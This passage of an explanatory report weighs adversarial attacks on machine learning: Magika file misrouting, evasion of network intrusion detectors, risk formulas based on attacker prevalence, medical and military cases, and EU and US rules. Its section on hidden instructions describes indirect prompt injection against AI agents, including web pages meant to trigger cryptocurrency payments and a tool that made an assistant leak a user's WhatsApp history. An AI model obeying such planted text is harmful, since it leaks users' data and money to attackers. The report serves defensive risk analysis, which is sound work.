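Even so, an error by a component that only sorts files can matter a great deal. In an invented example, suppose that the right scanner misses 5% of malicious files and the wrong one misses 80%. If an attacker can get 90% of files sent to the wrong scanner, the share that gets through is

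$$0.9\times 0.80+0.1\times 0.05\approx 73\% .$$

If a defence reduces misrouting to 20%, the share falls to 20%, although neither scanner has improved.

Nasr and colleagues tried several defences before they found one good enough to use. Retraining Magika in secret, so that its weights no longer matched the published ones, cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from 90% to 35%. But an attacker could regain most of that success by training several substitute networks and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered changes of up to 15.

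The defence that Google adopted scrambles each block of 16 bytes with a secret key before the network reads it. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, and adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker gained little from training 512 substitute networks with other keys. The defence would not stop someone who obtained the key or who could test a very large number of files against the real system.

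### The dispute over intrusion detectors

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples are a practical threat to network intrusion detectors that use machine learning to monitor traffic for signs of a break-in. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that attacks on these detectors face constraints that attacks on images do not. An attacker can change any pixel in an image, but a detector usually works with summary figures, such as how long a connection lasts and how many packets travel in each direction. Attackers can influence these figures only through the traffic they send, and they do not control how the victim's computer replies. The altered traffic must also remain valid and still do its damage. Because the detector reports to the network's managers, outsiders do not see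 results they could use to improve an attack.

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research published since 2022 and picked out three attacks that came closest to being practical. They found a catch in each:

- *Random padding.* Adding meaningless bytes to packets takes no knowledge of the detector, but it can make malicious traffic easier to spot.
- *Indirect observation.* Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, infer how a detector behaves from signs such as response times and processor use. These signs also change with the load on the network, and watching for a long time increases the risk of discovery.
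- *A substitute detector.* Attackers can train their own detector on intercepted traffic and use it for a transfer attack. The published version assumes that they have half of the target's training data.

Other researchers think outsiders can get feedback. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025), the attacker sends test traffic to a computer behind the detector. If the traffic reaches a closed port, the computer typically returns an error message. The attacker therefore learns whether the detector let the traffic pass, and can use these yes-or-no answers to refine the next attempt. This weakens the argument that detectors give outsiders no feedback, at least on networks that let such error messages out.

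elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining would make an attacker's knowledge out of date. They built three detectors, gave the attacker full access to them and let the attacker alter the summary figures directly. A one-step gradient attack reduced the accuracy of one neural network from 99.7% to 75.6%. The researchers then retrained the network on a further day's traffic, which contained no adversarial examples, and repeated the attack using the old weights. Accuracy recovered to 93.8%.

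Accuracy overstates how well the detector withstood the attack and recovered, because it also counts harmless traffic that the detector correctly let through. The neural network caught nearly all the malicious traffic before the attack, only 51% during it, and 88% after retraining, when about one malicious connection in eight still escaped. Retraining would also help less against an attacker who could obtain the new weights every day. The results support using frequent updates to hinder attackers, but they come from laboratory detectors and a public dataset from 2018, so they cannot show how well a detector would do on a working network.

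In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, the same two researchers propose a defence that needs less computation, after testing about 2,200 configurations. At the largest perturbation size, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded against a small network with one hidden layer and 30 inputs. More than half succeeded against larger networks, even after adversarial training. But the researchers attribute part of the small network's advantage to a component that outputs zero for every negative input, which hides the gradients that the attacks follow. Athalye and colleagues defeated defences that hide gradients by adapting their attacks, whereas this experiment used only standard attacks.

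The sceptics have a good case that an outsider would struggle to use gradients against a detector, but their case that detectors are hard to evade is weaker. They themselves consider random padding the most practical attack, and they expect retraining to do little to stop it because the attack doesn't rely on the detector's weights.

### Hidden instructions for AI agents

An attacker who wants to mislead an AI agent only needs to place text where the agent will read it. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), this works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one continuous sequence of text, and nothing in the sequence marks which parts are instructions. Besides web pages and files, an attacker can use a support ticket or the output of another program, according to *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*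 (Salbego, 2026).

Such text is already on the public web. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, so they were evidently meant for machines. A small number of templates accounted for most of the instances. Site owners and ordinary contributors can also add such instructions, so the instances are not necessarily all criminal attacks.

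One page in 100,000 is rare for a single user but not for a large company. An agent that reads 200 pages a day would come across hidden instructions about once every 500 days, if those pages resemble the ones in the study. A company running 10,000 such agents would come across them about 20 times a day. The real rate could be higher, because attackers have reason to put their text where agents are likely to look.

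Some of these pages are clearly meant to steal. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Such pages are evidence of attempted theft, but they don't show that any theft succeeded. The following month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Ready-made tools would make such attacks easier to develop.

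SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a blog post, cites a finding by the security company Check Point that detections of prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. That is about 1,000 times the rate that Khodayari and Acharya found, but Check Point's figure is the share of prompts its software flagged, while theirs is the share of web addresses with an instance that researchers confirmed. Neither figure measures how often agents obeyed the injected instructions. If Check Point's software wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, about half of its detections would be false alarms. A steady rate of false alarms would not explain a fivefold rise, though a change in the software or in the customers using it might.

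Researchers have repeatedly shown that AI agents can obey an attacker's instructions. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that a seemingly harmless tool could make an assistant send a user's entire WhatsApp history to a stranger. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside a web browser, and the memory that an agent carries from one task to the next. These demonstrations were meant to expose weaknesses, so they do not measure how often criminals succeed.

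The best evidence on success rates is still Gray Swan's public contest, in which attacks sometimes succeeded against every model. Attempts are well documented, but there are far fewer records of attacks causing actual harm. Few of the harmful incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected involved an attacker, though some attacks may go unrecorded because a victim whose agent quietly leaked data might never find out.

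At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the design of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). This is one specialist's assessment, but it fits the laboratory evidence that adaptive attacks defeat most published defences.

### Why the threat-model objection is weaker for agents

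Critics of laboratory research on images objected that it studied attackers who used difficult methods under artificial limits, when real attackers had easier options. With agents, the laboratory attack is nearly the same as the easy option. Most contest participants and most criminals can write text and see whether it works. They need no gradients, and no rule limits how much they may write.

An attack written as text on a web page also usually reaches the model unchanged, whereas a sticker has to work from several distances and in changing light, and compression can weaken a perturbation in a picture. One page can also carry the attack to every agent that visits it.

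People who attack agents are also more likely to know their target. Many agents run on a few widely available language models, so an attacker can pay for access to the same model and practise on it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had to obtain four cars and drive them around a roof to learn which stickers worked.

Part of the objection still stands, because Gray Swan's contestants knew more than most real attackers would. Someone who plants text on a public page usually does not know what the user asked the agent to do, whether the agent can send email, or which filters the text must pass. The contest results therefore probably overstate the chance that an attack on any one page will succeed. The contest still resembles real attacks more closely than a white-box test on small pictures resembles an attack on a car.

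### From a model's error rate to a system's

An attack's effect on a system depends on how often it fools the model and on whether the attacker has to succeed every time or only once. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working at each of ten independent opportunities. If the attacker needs all ten, as when hiding a sign from a car that remembers what it has seen, the chance of success is about one in ten billion. If one is enough, as when stealing a password through an AI agent, the chance is 65%. A model with the same error rate under attack could therefore be safe enough in the first system but dangerous in the second.

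A system's memory can help attackers or defenders. It protects a car against attacks that hide signs, because one correct detection lasts until the car has passed. But it can also prolong the effect of an AI agent's mistake. SmarterArticles describes attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust in later sessions, so one successful attack keeps working after the original page has gone.

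The damage depends on what the system lets the model do. Hidden text on a web page can spoil a summary if the agent can only summarise pages, but it can cause a leak if the agent can also read private messages and send new ones. Removing one of those abilities may protect users more than a moderate improvement in the model would. Asking the user for permission is less reliable than it sounds. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious tool needed no approval of its own because it misused a tool the user had already approved.

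Tests of whole systems are slow, so they tend to be small. Testing one car took over two hours with three runs per sticker, and the team calculated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. The results also go out of date when the owner alters the product, as Google did after the Gmail study. The tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to try, so a better sticker could still work despite the 28 failures on four cars.

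Tests of the model remain useful for finding where a system might break. Nasr and colleagues found changes that fooled Magika on their own computers before they sent anything through Gmail. Those tests showed that Magika could mistake one file type for another, but the researchers had to follow the file through the rest of Gmail to learn that the mistake could let malware reach a user.

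## How should the risk of attack be weighed?

Adopters decide for themselves how to combine the answers to Comiter's suitability test. A short formula can help when the main concern is how often a system errs. It uses the system's error rate on clean inputs, its error rate on attacked inputs, and the share of inputs that come from an attacker, which is usually the hardest of the three to find out.

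### When does a hardened model pay off?

Let $q$ be attacker prevalence, the share of inputs that come from an attacker. A model with clean error $e$ and attacked error $a$ then has an expected error of

$$E=(1-q)\,e+q\,a .$$

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, complain that researchers nearly always test models with $q$ at 0 or 1, although real systems operate in between. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) sets $q$ to one half in most of its tests, which is still far higher than most systems are likely to face.

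Suppose an ordinary model has a clean error of 5% and an attacked error of 95%. A hardened model, trained to resist attacks, has a clean error of 10% and an attacked error of 45%. Their expected errors are $0.05+0.90q$ and $0.10+0.35q$. These are equal when

$$q=\frac{0.05}{0.55}\approx 9.1\% .$$

When attackers supply less than 9.1% of the inputs, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall than the hardened model, even though almost every attack on it succeeds. If attackers supply 1%, for example, the ordinary model errs on 5.9% of all inputs and the hardened model on about 10.4%.

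In general, if hardening adds $\Delta e$ to the clean error and takes $\Delta a$ off the attacked error, it pays off once

$$q>\frac{\Delta e}{\Delta e+\Delta a}.$$

Samsinger and colleagues derive the same rule and apply it to published results on CIFAR-10. One well-known form of adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, and it was worth using only if attackers supplied more than about 17% of the pictures. They also compared four versions of a training method that takes less computation. The undefended network was best when attackers supplied up to about 10% of the pictures. One version was best between 10% and 30%, another was best above that, and the other two were never best.

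Even a perfect defence is worth building only if attacks are common enough. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that every attack on a hardened one fails. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of its inputs, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. Bunzel found that robust models lost 4 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs. On these assumptions, a 4-point loss would be worthwhile only if attackers supplied more than 4.2% of inputs, and a 14-point loss only if they supplied more than 14.7%, before counting the cost of training.

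### The 7.1% case

The 7.1% threshold that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced came from a defence for ImageNet classifiers. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a network to give similar scores to a picture and to an attacked copy of it. Under attack, the network classified 27.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Its accuracy on unattacked pictures fell to 72%. Together with the 7.1% threshold, these figures imply that the fall was about two percentage points.

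A third network in the comparison had ordinary adversarial training without the pairing. It had a lower clean error than the paired network and a lower attacked error than the undefended one, but Gilmer and colleagues note that at every value of $q$ one of the other two was a better choice.

The 7.1% threshold soon proved too low, because the original tests had used attacks of at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran an attack for up to 1,000 steps and reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.6%. Even if the same attack made an undefended network misclassify every picture, the defence would prevent only 0.6 errors per 100 attacked pictures. It would then be worth using only if attackers supplied at least about 78% of the inputs.

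Engstrom and colleagues tested the networks that the developers had released, and the developers replied that their published results came from different, unreleased ones. The 27.9% figure may therefore have been right for those unreleased networks. Even so, the threshold depends heavily on the attack used to measure $a$. The measured error is only a lower bound, so a weak attack can make a defence seem worthwhile at a value of $q$ where it is not.

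### Comparing a model with people

Adopters often have a third option, which is to keep an existing human process. Suppose that people err on 10% of inputs, whether or not an attacker chose them. The ordinary model is better only while

$$0.05+0.90q<0.10,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<5.6\% .$$

The hardened model now only matches people when nobody attacks, and does worse than they do when somebody does. An adopter who compares only the two models could choose the hardened one because it looks safer, and replace a better human process with it.

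Mistakes under attack often cost more than ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that approves loans. An ordinary borrower who should have been refused may still repay some of the money, or a court may recover it, while a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If each error under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the model beats people while

$$q<\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.85k}.$$

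With $k=10$ the threshold falls from 5.6% to about 0.6%. With $k=1{,}000$ it is about one input in 17,000.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very rare and their consequences mild. If hardening a model raised its clean error from 5% to 10%, the model would make about 5,000 more mistakes in every 100,000 inputs. If ten of those inputs came from attackers, hardening would prevent about five mistakes.

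### Can an organisation measure attacker prevalence?

Raff and colleagues recommend that organisations carefully check a random sample of a model's outputs, partly because this gives a probable upper limit on $q$. If attackers supplied 0.6% of the inputs, a random sample of 500 would contain no attacks only about 5% of the time. An auditor who checks 500 inputs and finds no attacks therefore has fairly good evidence that $q$ is below 0.6%. To get equally good evidence that $q$ is below one in 17,000, the auditor would need to check about 51,000 inputs and find no attacks.

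These samples are useful only if auditors can recognise an attack, which is easier for a phishing page than for a borderline X-ray. They also cover only the past. *The Adaptive Arms Race* treats $q$ as a property of the model's environment and suggests retraining the defence if $q$ changes. But attackers choose whether to attack, and their choice depends partly on the model.

Samsinger and colleagues work out when an attack is worthwhile. Suppose that an attempt costs $c$, a success is worth $B$, and a failure brings a penalty of $F$. Someone who has already developed the method gains by attacking whenever the chance of success is above

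$$\frac{c+F}{B+F}.$$

If an attempt costs £1, a success is worth £100 and failure has no penalty, attacking is profitable at any success rate above 1%. A rational attacker would then attack both example models as often as possible, and $q$ would rise to the largest share of inputs attackers can control. Samsinger and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because attacks are cheap and few attackers face punishment.

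A penalty can change which model is the better choice. If each failure costs the attacker £200, attacks are profitable only when more than 67% succeed. Attacking the ordinary model, where 95% succeed, would still be profitable, but attacking the hardened one, where 45% succeed, would not. If attackers control 7% of the inputs and $q$ is treated as fixed, the ordinary model has the lower expected error, 11.3% against about 12.5%. But if attackers would leave the hardened model alone, its error would be only 10%, making it the better choice. The simple formula therefore undervalues a defence that deters attackers.

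Records from a human process can also make deployment look too safe. They show how often people tried to deceive human staff, but more people may try if an organisation replaces the staff with a network that attackers know to be weak. $q$ also tends to rise with the stakes, because a successful attack is worth more, so the systems with the lowest thresholds often attract the most attacks.

### Shared failures and permanent harm

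An average also doesn't show whether mistakes happen separately or all at once. If 1,000 offices each face one attack a year with a 5% chance of success, an average of 50 attacks succeed each year. If the offices rely on different people whose mistakes are independent, the yearly total stays close to 50 and is almost never more than 75. But if every office uses the same network and every attacker uses the same method, which has a 5% chance of working in any given year, then on average no attack succeeds in 19 years out of 20, and all 1,000 succeed in the other year. An insurer or a power grid might survive 50 failures in a year but not 1,000.

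This example is extreme because real attacks do not transfer perfectly, but shared failure is a realistic concern. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that attackers can design one perturbation that fools a network when added to any input. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that most successful medical image networks started from one of a few public ImageNet models, which may make transfer attacks easier.

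If a single attack could do permanent harm, an adopter cannot safely start with a guess about $q$ and correct it once attacks turn out to be common. The adopter should compare the options at the highest value of $q$ consistent with the evidence, even if a lower value seems more likely.

### What do fallbacks change?

A model rarely has to be used on its own. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) separates the damage from an attack into the probability that it succeeds and the probability that nobody detects it. Human review lowers the second. If an attack fools the model 95% of the time and a reviewer stops 80% of the successful attacks, 19% of attacks do harm. Alternatively, the model could refer suspicious inputs to a person instead of deciding, though it would also refer some clean inputs unnecessarily.

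The table compares four arrangements with the human process that errs 10% of the time. The third row assumes that the reviewer corrects none of the model's errors on clean inputs. The fourth assumes that the model refers 90% of attacked inputs and 10% of clean ones to people, who find them no harder to judge than the rest.

| Arrangement | Clean error | Attacked error | Better than people while $q$ is below | Same, if errors under attack cost ten times as much |
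|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model alone | 5% | 95% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Hardened model alone | 10% | 45% | Never better | Never better |
| Ordinary model with a reviewer | 5% | 19% | 36% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary model that refers suspicious inputs | 5.5% | 18.5% | 35% | 5.0% |

If the reviewer stopped 90% of successful attacks, the error rate under attack would fall to 9.5% and the ordinary model would outperform people at any value of $q$. These figures are invented. A real reviewer may have too little time, and one who checks only a system's alerts will not catch attacks that prevent an alert.

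A second sensor helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Suppose an attack hides an object from a camera 95% of the time, and the sensors fail independently. Two such cameras will both miss the object about 90% of the time. If the second sensor is instead a radar that misses the object 10% of the time, both will miss it 9.5% of the time.

This protection increases false alarms, because the system reports an object whenever either sensor detects one. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes, the system does so on almost 10%. It is also easier to make the system report an object that is not there, since an attacker needs to fool only one sensor. Requiring both sensors to detect an object would reduce false alarms and make false objects harder to create, but it would also make real ones easier to hide.

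Limiting what a system may do reduces the harm an error can cause. If a cap on automatic payments reduces $k$ from 10 to 2, the ordinary model does better than people until $q$ reaches 2.9%, up from 0.6%, even though the network is just as fragile.

An organisation can also limit who may submit inputs. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to check the identity of people submitting invoices. Fraudsters passed the check with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have required people to register in person and given them a cryptographic key to sign their invoices. A better face recognition network might have made the fraud harder, but the office did not need to rely on face recognition.

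### Medical claims and diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues were among the first to apply these concerns to medicine. They built three networks, modelled on leading medical systems, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in X-rays and melanoma in pictures of skin. White-box and black-box attacks both succeeded against all three. Finlayson, Bowers, Ito and colleagues later suggested in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that regulators should assess resistance to attack when they review medical devices. This assessment would be a condition of approval, but regulators would not have to refuse every fragile device.

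Most machine learning in American healthcare was used to process insurance claims at the time, according to the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). Some providers were already manipulating claims by "upcoding", or choosing the billing codes that pay the most. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson says such practices could be considered "proto-adversarial attacks".

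Attacker prevalence could be high for claims, because providers choose what to submit and gain directly from a favourable decision. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States was as high as $272 billion in 2011. That is about 8% even of the larger amount the country spent on healthcare in 2016, $3.3 trillion. This percentage is a share of spending rather than of claims, and much of the fraud may involve no attempt to fool a model. Still, it suggests that $q$ could exceed the 5.6% threshold.

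But human staff also miss upcoding, so their error rate under attack is probably above 10%. If it were 40%, the ordinary model would be better for any $q$ below 8.3%. An insurer can also later recover the money lost to many of the mistakes. It could therefore reasonably use a fragile model to approve small claims, audit a random sample and send large claims to people. Hardening the model might be a poor choice if the extra errors on clean claims meant that more patients had legitimate claims refused.

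Diagnosis is different, because the patient and the doctor normally both want the right answer. If almost nobody attacks the scans, the ordinary model's 5% error is better than the hardened model's 10%, and restricting the ordinary model because of its error under attack would harm patients. But the same network could attract attackers if its output determined who gets paid. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for some treatments, and drug trials to rely more on algorithms that measure patients' responses from images. They cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for cancer drugs four years after approval, which would be a strong incentive to alter those images.

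Small perturbations would be useful to someone committing fraud with medical scans. A fraudster could instead submit another patient's scan, but retinas and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so a computer could detect the swap by comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones, which a perturbed scan would still match. Hospitals also take these images in a standard way, so the attacker does not have to cope with changing light and angles, as someone putting stickers on road signs does. Human review may be least useful for borderline scans, where specialists often disagree about the diagnosis.

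Later research on the danger is mixed. *LatAtk*, a paper that proposes a new attack on medical images, cites work by Ma and colleagues showing that attacks on such images succeed with smaller perturbations than attacks on ordinary photographs. The same work found the attacks easy to detect because they altered large areas outside the diseased tissue. The new attack therefore focuses its changes on the diseased areas, so detectors designed for the earlier attacks may be less effective against it.

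Raff and colleagues wrote in 2023 that health institutions did not yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks. Criminals mainly used ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays, and someone who wanted to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the medical record than the scan. This supports a low $q$ for ordinary diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about insurance claims, where the provider can attack without breaking into anything. A hospital should also expect to correct mistakes slowly. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most American hospitals were still using a 1978 edition of the standard disease codes.

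### Military target recognition

In war, an opponent has a strong motive to deceive and can control much of a network's input. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, found that attacks needing full access to a model would probably be impractical against well-protected Air Force systems. But the chapter warns of camouflage and transfer attacks, which do not need that access.

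Suppose the enemy has tried to deceive the system in 30% of the scenes it examines. The ordinary model from the earlier example would err on 32% of scenes and the hardened one on 20.5%. People would do far better than either model if they erred on only 10% of scenes, deceptive or not, but people can be deceived too. Waltzman and Szayna tell a story in which an American tank brigade's vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, and its crews shoot at their own side and kill six soldiers. They based the story on a real event in which the tanks had no computer vision. If soldiers erred on 10% of ordinary scenes and 40% of deceptive ones, their overall error would be 19%, almost the same as the hardened model's.

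Keeping the model secret could matter more than hardening it. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of it. If the ordinary model erred on 33% of attacked scenes, it would err on 13.4% of all scenes and do better than the soldiers. An enemy that captured a copy of the model could raise the overall error rate back to 32%.

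The right choice also depends on which mistakes matter most. The National Academies chapter notes that a system for selecting targets may need high precision, meaning that nearly everything it identifies as a target is one, even if it misses many others. A surveillance mission may need to find as many targets as possible and accept more false alarms. A single false identification could be fatal in a weapon that fires automatically, but a network that suggests where an analyst should look can make many without killing anyone.

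Human control is the obvious fallback for the weapon, and the chapter recommends research on measures up to direct human intervention. It also discusses "watchdog" systems, which take over when a network's output goes outside set limits. But a false target can produce an output that looks normal, which the watchdog would let through. The chapter also found that researchers did not yet understand well how adversarial attacks affect people and AI working together. An army therefore cannot assume that a soldier who approves each target will stop 80% of successful attacks, the share the reviewer stops in the table. It would have to measure the figure in tests where soldiers have as little time as in combat and an opponent tries to deceive both them and the network.

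## What do laws and standards require?

Organisations that deploy a fragile network often put other people at risk, which is a common reason to regulate a decision by law. The European Union has passed a law that will make resistance to attack a condition of selling certain AI systems from December 2027. The United States has no comparable federal law. Its agencies and armed forces have rules about testing, while private companies mostly have voluntary guidance.

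### What Article 15 asks for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places many of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes biometric systems such as face recognition. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device, that other EU law already regulates.

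Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical solutions for cybersecurity must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This description of adversarial examples is about as broad as the definition Gilmer and colleagues use.

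Researchers call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", but the EU AI Act treats it as part of cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mainly to mean resistance to errors and faults that no attacker caused. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both the robustness and the cybersecurity provisions.

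The word "appropriate" in Article 15 leaves the hardest decisions open. The article sets no maximum error rate under attack and does not list the attacks that a system must withstand. It requires both accuracy and cybersecurity but gives no rule for trading one against the other. A provider whose network reads X-rays could reasonably argue that hardening it is not appropriate, because hardly anyone attacks such networks. That argument would be harder to make for a network that approves insurance claims. The article does not specify how much evidence about attackers either provider would need.

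### When the requirement starts to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements in July 2026, after the Commission proposed a delay in 2025. Article 15 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The two main reasons given in the regulation are that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

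A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards with no new obligations. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. That could discourage providers from fixing known weaknesses, although some fixes might be too small to count as significant. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so police forces could not rely on the exemption indefinitely.

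The amended Act also makes explicit a second way to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, through the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on the security of products with digital components. A system that meets that law's requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the manufacturer's formal declaration covers them. Those requirements therefore still formally include adversarial examples, but their effect in practice may depend largely on how closely anyone examines the declaration.

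### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a provider can follow. They are voluntary, but once the EU has listed one in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

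To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft standard could skip its final vote if the consultation before it went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because a technical committee is deciding much of what the law will mean.

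The draft most relevant to adversarial fragility is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which sets out cybersecurity specifications. A provider first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. It then chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack, and tests and documents those measures. The draft has separate clauses on which attacks are relevant, how much the attacker knows and what result is acceptable. Because the process starts from each system's circumstances, two providers could justify different threat models.

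The draft accepts that nobody can eliminate these risks. If a particular technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible given how many defences have failed, but it means the standard guarantees less than its name might suggest.

The draft also defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". A phishing page that a criminal designed from scratch might not qualify. However, the draft has a broader term, "model evasion", for attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, and it defines prompt injection separately. The final standard could still cover realistic attacks if its tests follow the broader terms. In mid-2026, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* listed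 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

### Who checks compliance in Europe?

The Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that providers must run a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment. Providers of most Annex III systems do this assessment themselves. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need an outside assessor, and their providers can avoid this by applying harmonised standards in full. Annex I products follow their own sector's procedures, which must now also cover Article 15.

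A provider may not sell a system that does not meet the requirements of Article 15, and authorities can withdraw such a system from the market or recall it. But a failed test does not automatically show that a system violates Article 15. Even if an attack fools a network 90% of the time, the provider can argue that nobody would use that attack, or that a human reviewer would catch the mistakes.

### Federal rules in the United States

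The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a taxonomy of attacks on AI in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. It also reviews defences, and identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof about a network's outputs) as those that have held up best against evasion, though it notes that they reduce accuracy or need a lot of computation. Following the taxonomy is voluntary, but it is useful for writing a threat model.

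Federal agencies have firmer duties under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which replaced its 2024 rules on how agencies use AI. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect its expected use and assess its likely effects. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal. It must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer waives the requirement in writing. The memorandum does not limit error rates under adversarial attack, so an agency could meet the testing requirement by testing mainly on ordinary inputs.

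### How the US military tests for the worst case

Military testers usually measure a machine's performance at selected settings, such as particular speeds and altitudes, and estimate its performance between them. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know the exceptions, such as speeds near the speed of sound. A neural network's failures can be scattered between the tested settings, and no theory predicts where. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore warns that estimating between tested settings tends to make AI-enabled systems look more predictable than they are.

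The guidebook advises government test teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst case, they can use a program that searches for failures, choosing each test based on earlier results. Such programs need a simulated environment that the department has approved for this use. Sometimes teams can also mathematically calculate a limit on a network's worst errors.

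Test teams should also check whether the whole system can cope when its network fails. One design, called runtime assurance, pairs the network with a less capable but more dependable backup. A monitor continually selects which of the two to use. It might check, for example, whether a very small change to the input would alter the network's output. The test team then has to confirm that the monitor detects unreliable outputs in time, that the system switches quickly enough and that the backup can do the task.

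The guidebook's worst case includes failures that no enemy caused. It leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a separate guidebook, which was still being prepared. A team following the guidebook could therefore find a damaging input without asking whether an enemy could produce it.

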